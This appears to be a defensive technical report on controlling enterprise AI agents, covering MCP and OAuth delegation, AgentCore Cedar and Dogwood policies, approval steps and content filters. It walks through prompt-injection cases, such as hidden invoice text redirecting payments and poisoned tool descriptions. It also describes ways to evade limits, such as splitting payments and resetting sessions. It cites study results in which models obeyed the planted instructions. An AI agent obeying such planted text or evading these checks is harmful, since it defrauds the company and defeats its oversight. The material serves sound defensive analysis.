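The extension is optional and, according to its Model Context Protocol documentation, off by default. It works only if the identity provider, the client and the tool's authorisation server all support it. At launch, Okta was the only supported identity provider. The clients included Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, and the first servers came from Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, reports that Claude later gained support for Datadog, Notion and Slack.

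Central approval prevents Maria from granting access she has no authority to give. It also makes an administrator's mistake more serious, because one wrong setting can connect a whole department to a server without anyone being prompted to question it. The project advertises a single audit trail across all connectors, but that trail covers access decisions, so an investigator still needs the payment server's records to find out which invoice the agent paid.

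### How many servers use OAuth

Articles about MCP security often repeat that 8.5% of about 5,200 servers use OAuth and 53% use static keys. The figures come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published that October by Astrix, which sells tools for managing agents' credentials. Astrix downloaded the README files, which explain how to use a program, from 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to classify the credentials they mentioned. It did not check whether anyone was running the published code. The model classified about 30% of the repositories as not containing a real MCP server, so the percentages appear to rest on fewer than 4,000 servers. The model could not identify the type of credential in 26.4% of cases.

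In a newer study, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at servers in operation. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. A manual check of 100 found one false positive.

| | Skverer, October 2025 | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 |
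|---|---|---|
| What the study examined | README files on GitHub | Live servers reachable from the internet |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 30.45% |
| Static keys or tokens | 53% | 29.00% |
| No credentials | About 12% | 40.55% |
| Unknown type | 26.4% | None |

The two studies counted different things, so they don't show that OAuth use more than tripled in seven months. Much of the code on GitHub is for servers that run on a developer's own machine, where the specification advises against OAuth. The later figures are better evidence about deployed servers, but they leave out servers on private company networks, the ones many businesses care about most.

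The 40.55% of servers with no authentication is also less alarming than it looks, because most of those that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations. But one was a real customer database, meant for internal use, that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers to anyone who connected.

Static keys persist partly because many of the services behind the tools don't support OAuth, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, an April 2025 post by the security firm Trail of Bits. Tools for these services have to ask the user for an API key, which often ends up in a configuration file.

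Servers that use OAuth can also implement it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common kind, present in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register with an authorisation server automatically. Some servers accepted any return address from an anonymous applicant. An attacker could register there, persuade a user to approve what looked like a normal request, and receive the user's authorisation code.

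These 119 servers are not typical of OAuth servers and probably under-represent well-protected company servers. The researchers could test only servers that offered automatic registration and let an outsider complete a login, and they excluded 316 that had strict enterprise access controls. The finding still supports a change in the July specification, which deprecates automatic registration in favour of a document that each client publishes about itself at a fixed web address. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the old method will keep working for now but will be removed in a future version.

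### When agents call other agents

Of the 119 servers, 81 connected onward to another service, so even one agent using one tool often involves two linked authorisations. Adding more agents makes the links harder to preserve.

Suppose Maria tells a general assistant to clear this week's invoices and allows payments to approved vendors only. The assistant passes the job to the invoice agent, which matches invoices to purchase orders. The invoice agent then asks a payment agent, run by an outside provider, to send the money. The table shows the token at each step when everything works, and then one way it can go wrong.

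| Token presented to | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Maria | Assistant | None | invoices:read payments:approved-vendors |
| Payment agent | Maria | Invoice agent | Assistant | payments:approved-vendors |
| Payment system, chain intact | Maria | Payment agent | Invoice agent, assistant | payments:approved-vendors |
| Payment system, chain lost | Payment agent | None | None | payments:create |

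Maria is missing from the last row because the payment agent used its own credentials instead of exchanging the token it received. This is the easiest approach for a developer to build, and every payment will succeed. But the payment system can't apply Maria's limits, and anyone reading its log can trace a payment only to the payment agent.

The restriction to approved vendors is lost for a different reason. Each service defines its own scopes, and the provider has no `payments:approved-vendors` scope. Someone has to map it to one the provider does have, and the closest match, `payments:create`, covers any vendor. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, since the provider may offer no narrower permission.

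Even an intact chain is of limited use in access decisions. Jones and colleagues' standard lets a token record earlier actors by nesting them inside the current one, but it calls these entries "informational only" and forbids using them to decide access. The payment system may therefore consider Maria and the payment agent, but not the assistant. If the assistant had just read an email from a stranger, the company might well want to block any payment the assistant started, but the standard doesn't let the payment system use the nested entry to do so.

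The rule makes sense because the issuer of the latest token has not necessarily authenticated the earlier actors, as McGuinness (2026) explains in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual proposal to the IETF from April. The issuer may only have copied their names from the token it received. The payment provider would be relying on the company's word, and perhaps on the word of every other organisation in between.

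McGuinness proposes a common format for recording actors, so that their details are kept when one kind of token replaces another. Each actor would carry the name of the organisation that assigned its identifier, because two companies could both have an "invoice-agent", and ideally a label showing that it is an AI agent. McGuinness also warns against inferring the actor from the OAuth client, as many systems now do, because several agents can share one client registration. The format would make the chain in the third row easier to read. McGuinness deliberately leaves open whether a given agent may act for Maria and how scopes should shrink along the chain. The proposal has no formal standing, and the April version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

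The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet solve the problem either. According to its August 2026 roadmap, authorisation still assumes that a person approves access in a browser. The roadmap's priorities include support for agents that work for an absent user or hand narrower authority to sub-agents. The planned work builds on token exchange, the ID-JAG and workload identity. It also includes finishing Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to its holder's cryptographic key so that a stolen token is useless on its own.

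For now, a company has most control over the links within its own systems. It can require the assistant and the invoice agent to exchange Maria's token at the same authorisation server. That server can refuse to issue a broader scope than the one it receives, and can keep its own record of each exchange. The payment provider has no equivalent of `payments:approved-vendors`, so the company itself has to check that the vendor is approved before sending the request.

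## How a tool call is allowed or refused

A gateway sits between a company's agents and their tools, so the company can keep its vendor check in one place. If the check were in the agent's harness or the payment tool instead, every new agent or tool would need its own copy, and an auditor would have to find them all.

Amazon's gateway is part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The feature that applies rules to tool calls became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Administrators write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source authorisation language, and store them in a policy engine that they attach to the gateway.

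### From tool call to verdict

AWS's June 2026 post *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* sets out the order of events, which for the invoice agent is as follows.

1. The gateway validates the access token that arrives with the call.
2. If the company has installed a request interceptor, the gateway runs it. This is the company's own code, which can look up facts, change the call's arguments or exchange the token for narrower credentials.
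3. The policy engine evaluates the Cedar rules and returns a verdict.
4. If the verdict is to allow the call, the gateway forwards it to the payment tool. A response interceptor can remove sensitive data from the result before the agent receives it.

Each Cedar rule covers a principal (who is calling), an action (the tool), a resource (here, the gateway) and a context (mainly the call's arguments). According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, an undated page, the principal's identifier comes from the token's subject, so when the invoice agent uses Maria's delegated token, the principal is Maria. A rule meant only for her agent has to test something else in the token.

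Interceptors are useful because Cedar can't look anything up. In AWS's example, an insurer wants to stop users in the EU from reading individual claims, but the users' locations are in a database. The interceptor fetches the user's location and writes it into the call's arguments, where a rule can test it. The model fills in the other arguments and could supply a location too, so the interceptor must overwrite any location the model supplied, as AWS's sample code does.

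When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the rules would always refuse, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (May 2026). Rules can also use scores from content filters. None of these checks applies to tool calls that bypass the gateway.

### Three payments

The two rules below let accounts-payable staff use the agent to pay three approved vendors, up to $5,000 at a time. A real policy would use the gateway's full Amazon identifier.

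```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___create_payment",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "accounts-payable" &&
  ["V-104", "V-220", "V-317"].contains(context.input.vendorId)
};

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"PaymentTool___create_payment",
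  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount > 5000 };
```

Cedar allows a call only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. An engine without rules therefore refuses every call.

| Call by Maria's agent | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to V-104 for an invoice | Matches | Does not match | Allowed |
| $8,000 to V-104 for an invoice | Matches | Matches | Refused |
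| $900 to V-220 to renew the document-signing subscription | Matches | Does not match | Allowed |

The author could have put the $5,000 limit in the permit rule and gotten the same three verdicts. But suppose a colleague later added a second permit rule, perhaps letting managers pay any vendor. A limit inside the first permit rule wouldn't restrict those payments, but the forbid rule would. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends forbid rules for restrictions that nobody should be able to override by accident.

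One broad rule is enough to undo default refusal. AWS's insurance example starts with a rule that permits every tool on the gateway, then forbids one tool to one group, so any tool added later is immediately open to everyone. Permitting tools one by one takes more work, but a tool that nobody wrote a rule for stays blocked.

The rule above also assumes that the payment tool counts in whole dollars. If the tool counts in cents, the limit is $50, and if it accepts several currencies, the rule would allow a payment of 5,000 pounds.

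### What fields leave out

The renewal passes because nothing in the call records that this payment commits the company to another year of service.

Adding a "purpose" field wouldn't help much, because the model would fill it in. An agent that treats the renewal as a routine bill would label it as one. AWS's May post makes a related distinction between a customer's tier, which comes from a signed token the model can't alter, and an order quantity, which the model supplies. Cedar can limit the quantity but can't verify that it's correct.

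The company therefore needs a fact from outside the model. An interceptor could look up the invoice number in the purchasing system and add a field showing whether an open purchase order covers the payment. A rule requiring such an order would refuse the renewal, because nobody ordered it. It would also refuse genuine emergency bills without one, so someone would have to handle those by hand.

Some instructions can't become rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) gives the example of telling agents to act in a customer's best financial interest, which sets no condition on any action, field or principal. "Don't take on new commitments" can't become a rule either until the company defines "commitments" using something it records, such as purchase orders.

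### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates one call at a time, so under the policy above, the agent could split the $8,000 payment into two payments of $4,000 and both would be allowed. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar with rules about what the agent did earlier in the same session. Such a rule can require a previous step, limit the number of calls or cap a running total. AWS's undated documentation lists these temporal rules as available in 16 regions and doesn't label them a preview.

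A limit on a running total can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) repeats an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word in the policy makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, so it refuses the third.

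It is less clear whether refused requests count towards a limit. AWS's August post says they do, but AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* says the engine records a "request" event for each authorised request and an "error" event for a refused one. An administrator who relies on such a limit should test it.

The totals also cover only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. Starting a new session resets the count, so AWS warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined caller. If the harness chooses the identifier, text planted in an invoice may not be able to reset the count. But a daily cap would be useless if the harness opened a new session for every invoice. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, rules can look back at most 24 hours, so another system, such as the payment system, has to enforce a monthly budget.

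### What the proofs cover

AWS's May post says that organisations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". Cedar supports part of that ambition.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS wrote a compact model of Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. AWS proved that the model refuses a call if any forbid rule matches or if no permit rule does, and that the order of the rules makes no difference. The proofs don't cover the larger Rust version that customers run, so AWS tests that version every day by feeding millions of random inputs to both versions and comparing the answers. By 2024, the proof work had uncovered four bugs and random testing another 21.

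Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error while it runs, for example by reading a field that doesn't exist. Ignoring a permit rule is safe because it can only lead to a refusal, but ignoring a forbid rule could remove the $5,000 limit without anyone noticing. Cedar's validator prevents these errors as long as the calls match the schema, which lists the available tools and their arguments.

A second tool, Cedar Analysis, examines a customer's own rules. It turns them into formulas to check every possible request, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. It can find a rule whose conditions contradict each other, a rule that allows everything, or a forbid rule that completely cancels a permit rule. It can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, the analysis finds that adding a condition to an exception allows more discounts, even though the change looks stricter. It can't determine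 whether that was intended. It also doesn't work on Dogwood's temporal rules, so a company that adds a running total can no longer formally analyse the rule set containing it.

### From plain language to Cedar

AgentCore can also use a language model to translate plain-language rules into Cedar policies. Software then checks that every tool and field in the policy exists, and Cedar Analysis looks for logical errors. If a check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

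These checks miss a valid policy that differs from what its author intended. For example, a model might translate the sentence "Accounts payable may pay approved vendors, and payments must not exceed $5,000." If it joins the two conditions with "or" instead of "and", the policy would allow a $4,000 payment to an unapproved vendor. The policy would still pass the checks for impossible and unlimited rules, because all its tools and fields exist, its conditions don't contradict each other, and it refuses some payments. According to AWS's August post, validation "doesn't confirm that the policy says what its author meant".

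Such errors are common in difficult cases. In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) gave leading models 375 access requirements to translate into Cedar. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 wrote valid policies at least 97% of the time, but only about a third of their policies met the full requirement. One requirement limits finance managers' payments to business hours and to approved invoices, but waives the invoice condition for anyone on the corporate network. A model could easily write that exception as a separate permit rule without the business-hours limit, which would allow payments at night. The scoring was strict, since one failed check failed the whole policy, and the models had one attempt without feedback. AWS's service does give feedback, but only on errors its checks can find.

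A better method is to settle what the policy must do before writing it. In *AutoCedar* (2026), Vatsa, Shome and colleagues had a reviewer, either a person or another model, approve short statements of what each requirement meant. Software used these statements to calculate which requests the policy had to allow and which it had to refuse, then checked the model's finished policy against both. The finished policy was equivalent to an independently prepared correct policy in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

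Another approach is to translate the rule back into English and have a model compare the result with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) does this for a different policy language. The check caught 26 of 31 errors and sent 10.5% of sentences to a person.

AWS returns each Dogwood policy beside its source sentence so the author can compare them. This helps, but people can also misread rules. In AWS's June post, for example, the code forbids policyholders from using a claims-summary tool, but a later paragraph says the same policy permits only policyholders. A short list of test calls with expected verdicts is more dependable. For the invoice agent, the list should include a small payment to an unapproved vendor, which would expose the "or" mistake.

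AWS also recommends starting in log-only mode, which works like Microsoft's report-only mode and shows the administrator which real payments the policy would have stopped.

### Where other platforms check

Microsoft's Conditional Access makes its decision earlier, when an agent requests a token. Once the invoice agent has a token for the payment system, Conditional Access doesn't distinguish between a payment of $1,200 and one of $8,000. The payment system, or a gateway in front of it, has to enforce the payment limit.

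Much of Salesforce's control is over access to data. *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* (Krishnaprasad, Salesforce engineering post, 26 May) describes a layer that applies the same row- and field-level access rules to people, programs and agents. For outside systems, Salesforce's integration product MuleSoft checks API calls for authentication, authorisation and rate limits, but only "where those policies are configured and enforced". The post includes no sample rules, so a buyer would need to ask whether MuleSoft can limit a payment by vendor and amount. Data restrictions alone wouldn't stop the renewal, because the agent needs the vendor's record to pay ordinary invoices.

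A buyer comparing these products with Google's or any other vendor's should ask whether rules can check the arguments of each call, or only the caller's identity and the tool requested.

### Human approval

A Cedar verdict is either allow or deny, so a company that wants a person to decide some payments needs an additional step. One option is an approval tool, like the one in AWS's August post that lets a bank's agent ask a supervisor to approve a charge. A Dogwood rule refuses any refund above $500 unless the session's history contains an approval for that charge from the past 30 minutes. The model can request approval but can't fabricate it, because the rule relies on the tool's recorded response.

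The bank's approval tool takes only a charge number, and the rule compares only that number. A supervisor who means to approve a $600 refund therefore also approves a $2,000 refund on the same charge, and the agent could reuse the approval within the half hour. AWS documents patterns that avoid both problems by matching the quantity and limiting each approval to one use. For the invoice agent, an approval should name the invoice, the vendor and the amount, and expire after one payment.

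Approval also depends on the reviewer's attention. After too many requests, reviewers can develop a habit of approving reflexively, known as approval fatigue. An attacker can exploit this by making the agent ask repeatedly.

### A test that treats the model as untrusted

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar compared rules, prompt-based defences and human approval in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (November 2026). They built a simulated workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools, such as email, files and equipment settings. They hid instructions in material the agent had to read, then checked whether any unauthorised action took place.

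Part of the study used real models as the agent, namely two small versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 156 attempts for each combination of defence and model.

| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
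| Hardened checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| Marking untrusted text, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |

Under the task-based rules, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attempts, but the rules blocked nearly all of those calls. The invoice agent's Cedar policy is more like the argument checks because its limits are the same for every task. A task-based policy would permit payment only to the vendor and for the amount on the invoice that Maria asked the agent to pay.

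A warning in the prompt did little against an attacker who kept trying. In a simulation using obedience rates measured on the smaller model, the attacker succeeded within ten attempts 99.8% of the time without a defence, 99.5% with the warning and 7.7% with task-based permissions. The warning had a slightly larger effect in estimates from the full runs, where the attacker's success rate within ten attempts fell from 99% to 91% for the smaller model and from 100% to 85% for the larger.

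The detector did much better than Aljumaily and colleagues had assumed, and on the larger model it stopped every attack. They had simulated such defences weakening under repeated attack. However, the detector was tested on fixed attack texts that nobody had adapted to evade it.

The quality of the rules also mattered. Of 33 variants of the attacks, a list of allowed tools would have let through 27, simple argument checks 18, hardened checks 6 and task-based permissions 1. Some variants used addresses that resembled permitted ones. AWS's guide to plain-language rules gives "when the email contains @example.com" as a good condition, but an address at `example.com.attacker.net` would also satisfy it.

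The results for human approval come only from simulation. The study also simulated data tracking, which marks a session once the agent has read untrusted material. When the model always obeyed the attacker, attacks succeeded in 23.1% of episodes under task-based permissions alone, with average harm of 0.69 on a ten-point scale. When a reviewer also had to approve even minor changes in marked sessions, the figures fell to 8.7% and 0.26. Without any rules, the attacker achieved a severe action every time despite review and tracking. The simulated reviewer initially caught about 74% of bad requests, but only about 36% after ten earlier requests. Automatically refusing everything after the first request reduced severe actions to 17.3%.

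These figures are weak evidence of how well a commercial platform would perform. The models were far smaller than those most companies would use, the researchers wrote all 13 tasks, and the reviewer was a formula. The task-based permissions also matched the list that the study used to judge which actions were authorised, which partly explains their near-perfect score. The advantage of rules over prompt warnings is easier to believe because it doesn't depend on how readily a model obeys.

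In the real runs, every attack that got past the task-based permissions occurred in one task. The agent was allowed to write a report, and the planted text included an instruction to put a false statement about equipment pressure in it. In the simulation, requiring approval only for the most severe actions added no protection, because the rules had already blocked those actions. Companies often set approval thresholds by amount, which would have the same weakness with the invoice agent, because a reviewer who sees only payments above $5,000 would never see the $900 renewal.

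## How content filters screen prompts, tool results and answers

Content filters, which vendors often call guardrails, give text a label or score, and the platform acts on the result. They are meant to detect problems such as an instruction to pay someone else, hidden in an invoice that an agent opens. A payment limit can't detect that instruction because it only compares two numbers.

A filter can screen content at five points. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice containing an instruction, in white type, for the agent to use a different bank account, and Maria asks the agent to pay the invoice.

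| Point | Text at that point | Sign of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| User prompt | Maria's request to pay the invoice | None |
| Retrieved text | Payment guidance that the harness looks up and adds to the prompt | None, unless someone has planted text there too |
| Tool result | The invoice, including the white line | The instruction itself |
| Tool arguments | A vendor, an amount and the fraudster's account number | A wrong number that looks like any other |
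| Final answer | Confirmation that the agent paid the invoice | None |

A company that screens only the prompt and the final answer, as it might for a chatbot, would miss this attack. A filter on the tool result has the best chance of catching it. A filter on the arguments probably wouldn't help, and a rule that compares the account number with the vendor's record would work better. Screening arguments is more useful for preventing data leaks, such as an email to a vendor that includes an employee's home address.

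Attackers can also manipulate an agent through the descriptions that tell it what each tool does. In a post of 30 June, Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent can't distinguish its owner's instructions from malicious ones that an upstream maintainer inserted in a tool description. It recommends screening these descriptions as well.

### What the products look for

Amazon's filters are called Bedrock Guardrails. Microsoft's are part of Foundry, and Microsoft calls the ones that detect attacks Prompt Shields.

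| Check | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Microsoft Foundry, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Categories such as hate, sexual content, violence and misconduct | Hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence |
| Attacks | Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract the system prompt | Attacks by the user, and attacks hidden in documents or tool results |
| Personal data | More than 30 types, which the filter can block or mask | Detection, in preview |
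| Answers against sources | A score for how well the source supports the answer | A similar check, in preview and for models only |

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails lets customers describe in plain language the topics it should block, such as investment advice. According to Redpanda, whose platform uses Bedrock Guardrails, most checks can run on inputs, outputs or both. The check for prompt attacks, which include jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training), runs only on inputs. A developer who wants to check a tool result for injection therefore has to submit it as an input.

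Masking replaces personal data with a placeholder. This suits a final answer, but masking data earlier could break an invoice agent, which needs the vendor's real account number to make the payment.

Checking answers against their sources catches errors that don't involve an attack. If the agent tells Maria that an invoice is due on the 30th, but the due date on the invoice is the 13th, comparing the two texts could reveal the mistake.

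Google's Model Armor and Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer offer some of the same protections. As of 2025, Model Armor screened prompts and responses for harmful content, prompt injection, sensitive data and malicious links. Salesforce's layer could mask personal data before a prompt went to an outside model, and it scored answers for toxicity. Buyers should ask both companies which protections apply to an agent's tool calls and results.

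### Settings that don't take effect

Foundry offers filters at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Microsoft described agent guardrails as a preview feature in June 2026, when they worked only for agents built in Foundry's agent service. Prompt Shields screens retrieved text as part of the user input, and some checks work only if the developer marks which part of that input is a document.

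The tool must also support screening. In April 2026, Microsoft listed eight tools that did, including Azure AI Search, SharePoint and Browser Automation, but not MCP servers. An administrator could therefore turn on injection detection for tool results, connect an invoice tool through MCP and get no screening of the invoices. Microsoft's runtime controls cover only the supported agents and tools, although Microsoft advertises them on its product page as working "at every stage of agent execution".

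An agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail of the model it uses, while an agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's. If the model's guardrail screens for violence and the agent's doesn't, nothing screens the agent for violence. Microsoft lets administrators require minimum filters for every model deployment in a subscription, but a company relying on that minimum should test whether an agent with a weaker guardrail can bypass it.

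The severity levels are also easy to misread. "Low" flags content of low severity and above, so it blocks the most, while "High" flags only the worst content. Microsoft's overview reverses this, labeling Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive". An administrator who followed the labels and chose High for safety would get the weakest filter. Only customers Microsoft has approved can turn these filters off.

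Microsoft's documentation is also inconsistent about Spotlighting, a preview feature that encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's request. The overview lists it as unsupported for agents, whereas Microsoft's guided set-up says it turns the feature on for agents that call tools. For models, Spotlighting is off by default. Microsoft warns that the encoding makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push a large document past the model's input limit.

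### Filters inside AgentCore Policy

Until June 2026, AgentCore customers who wanted to filter tool calls had to connect the filter to the gateway or the agent themselves. On 16 June, Amazon released an API that runs a single check at any step of an agent's work and returns a score (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Customers still had to write the code that determined what to do with the score. A day later, Amazon built that decision into the gateway's Cedar rules.

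AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) lists five regions for the feature: Northern Virginia, London, Stockholm, Sydney and Tokyo. The feature was generally available from the start, according to AWSInsider (2026). The filters can screen the inputs of every call through the gateway and the outputs of every call the rules allow.

The rule below stops the invoice agent from sending an email that appears to contain a password. It is adapted from a hands-on test in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* (Jinno, 2026).

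```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"EmailTool___send_email",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"finance-gateway"
)
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::SensitiveInformation(["PASSWORD"], [context.input.body])
    .maxConfidenceScore()
    .greaterThan(decimal("0.5"))
};
```

When the agent tries to send an email, the policy engine passes the body to Guardrails, which returns a score from 0 to 1. A filter rule blocks the call if the score is above 0.5. The rule screens only the field it names, so a password in the subject line would get through. Jinno also found that each filter rule must name the tool it covers, so a company can't write a single rule that covers all tools, and a new tool is unfiltered until someone writes a rule for it.

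Another kind of rule, `suppressOutput`, screens the result after the call has run and withholds it if the score is too high. This can keep planted text in an invoice from reaching the model. But it can't undo the call. If a rule withholds the result of a payment, the money has already been sent, and the agent gets an error that might prompt it to pay again.

AWS describes the policy engine's decisions as deterministic, according to AWSInsider. The comparison between score and threshold is deterministic, but the score can vary, so the rule as a whole is probabilistic. When Jinno sent the same violent sentence in Japanese four times, the gateway blocked it three times.

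### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold blocks more attacks and more legitimate work. In Jinno's test, AgentCore's defaults were 0.2 for harmful content and personal data and 0.4 for prompt attacks. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, current as of September 2026, gives 0.7 as an example of a reasonable starting point. It recommends running the filter in log-only mode on real traffic for days or weeks and checking a sample of the scores by hand before choosing the threshold.

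Checking a sample of the filter's scores by hand measures false alarms better than missed attacks. If only one tool result in 10,000 is malicious, a sample of a few hundred low scores will probably contain no attacks, even if the filter misses every one. A company needs to add known attacks to the traffic to learn how many the filter misses.

AgentCore has two LOG_ONLY settings, one for a single rule and one for the whole policy engine. An administrator who sets the engine to LOG_ONLY by mistake while testing a filter would also stop enforcing the $5,000 payment limit.

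This kind of trial is more limited in Foundry. According to Microsoft's overview, a model's filter can either label or block content, but an agent's filter can only block it. Microsoft advises switching from blocking to labelling when Prompt Shields raises false alarms, but by that account this isn't possible for agents.

### Delay and failure

Each filtering point in Foundry adds roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds. If an agent makes 20 tool calls and filters screen the prompt, every call, every result and the answer, the 42 checks would add about two to four seconds. The delay hardly matters when an agent pays invoices, but it could annoy a customer waiting for a chatbot to reply.

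Filtering output can delay an answer, because the filter can't evaluate the text until it is complete. When Jinno added a `suppressOutput` rule to a model that normally displayed its answer word by word, nothing appeared for about ten seconds, and then the whole answer arrived at once. In two other set-ups, the gateway rejected every streamed answer. Deleting the rule did not undo the change, which lasted until Jinno switched the policy engine to LOG_ONLY or replaced it.

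If a filter doesn't respond, the platform must either refuse the request (fail closed) or let it through unscreened (fail open). AgentCore appears to fail closed. When Jinno wrote one filter rule to cover two models, the gateway couldn't evaluate it for one of them and refused every request to that model, even harmless ones. Writing a separate rule for each model fixed the problem.

Salesforce's MuleSoft lets customers choose what happens when a content filter doesn't respond in time. By default, its gateway waits five seconds for Bedrock Guardrails to respond and then rejects the request. A "fail open" option instead lets traffic continue without moderation. An agent that drafts meeting notes could reasonably use this option, but it would be riskier for one that makes payments, because requests could bypass the filter whenever it was slow or overloaded.

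A filter that works as designed can also interrupt an agent. If Foundry detects a risk in a tool call or its result, the agent stops until the user sends another message. An agent that pays invoices overnight could stop at a false alarm and stay idle until someone messages it in the morning.

### Why most alerts are false

A filter's false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it misses. These rates alone don't determine what share of the filter's alerts will be correct, because that also depends on how common harmful items are.

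Suppose a company's agents receive a million tool results, of which 100 are malicious. Their filter catches 90% of the malicious results and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or about one in 112. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need 336 hours, more than eight working weeks. If the filter blocked automatically instead, it would interrupt legitimate work 9,999 times. For half the alerts to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

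Screening less text can help more than buying a slightly better filter. Suppose all 100 attacks arrive in 20,000 results from outside the company, such as emails and invoices. If the same filter screens only those results, it still catches 90 attacks but raises 199 false alarms, so almost a third of its alerts are real. But the company must define "outside" carefully, because an internal purchasing system may store notes that vendors wrote.

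The 10 missed attacks also matter, because an attacker may be able to send different versions of the same attack. If each version has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. Real attempts won't be fully independent, but an attacker who can see which ones fail may succeed more often than that.

### What the benchmarks measured

Most published tests of filters use harmful or manipulative prompts, not tool results with planted instructions. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research on filters against jailbreaks and found that evaluations often reported how many attacks a filter stopped but ignored the delay and memory use it added and its effect on harmless requests. It proposes measuring all of these, using the false positive rate for harmless requests.

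The review also distinguishes between attacks that get past the filter and attacks that succeed. Usually fewer succeed than get past the filter, because the model may refuse a harmful request that the filter missed. A buyer comparing vendors' figures needs to know which of the two each figure measures. The review sorts filters by six features, including whether they examine single words, whole messages or an entire session. A filter that examines one message at a time could miss an attack split across several.

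*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filter models on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 newly written for the study. Young reports that all the models did worse on the new prompts. The best model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

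However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. A filter that lets almost everything through is scored as correct on most of the harmless prompts in the public set, but the new set has few such prompts for it to get right. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
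|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard did perform worse on new prompts, but LlamaGuard's apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from a difference in the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. A high score on public prompts can therefore be misleading, but the study doesn't show that every filter gets worse on new ones.

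Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts were also harder. Many framed a harmful request as ordinary business, and the models misjudged 97% of these. In one example, someone says they work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. Whether that is an attack depends on who is asking. A filter can't determine that from the text, so an identity check would be a better defence.

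In more than a tenth of their responses, two of the filter models answered the prompt instead of classifying it, and some of those answers contained the harmful material the prompt had requested.

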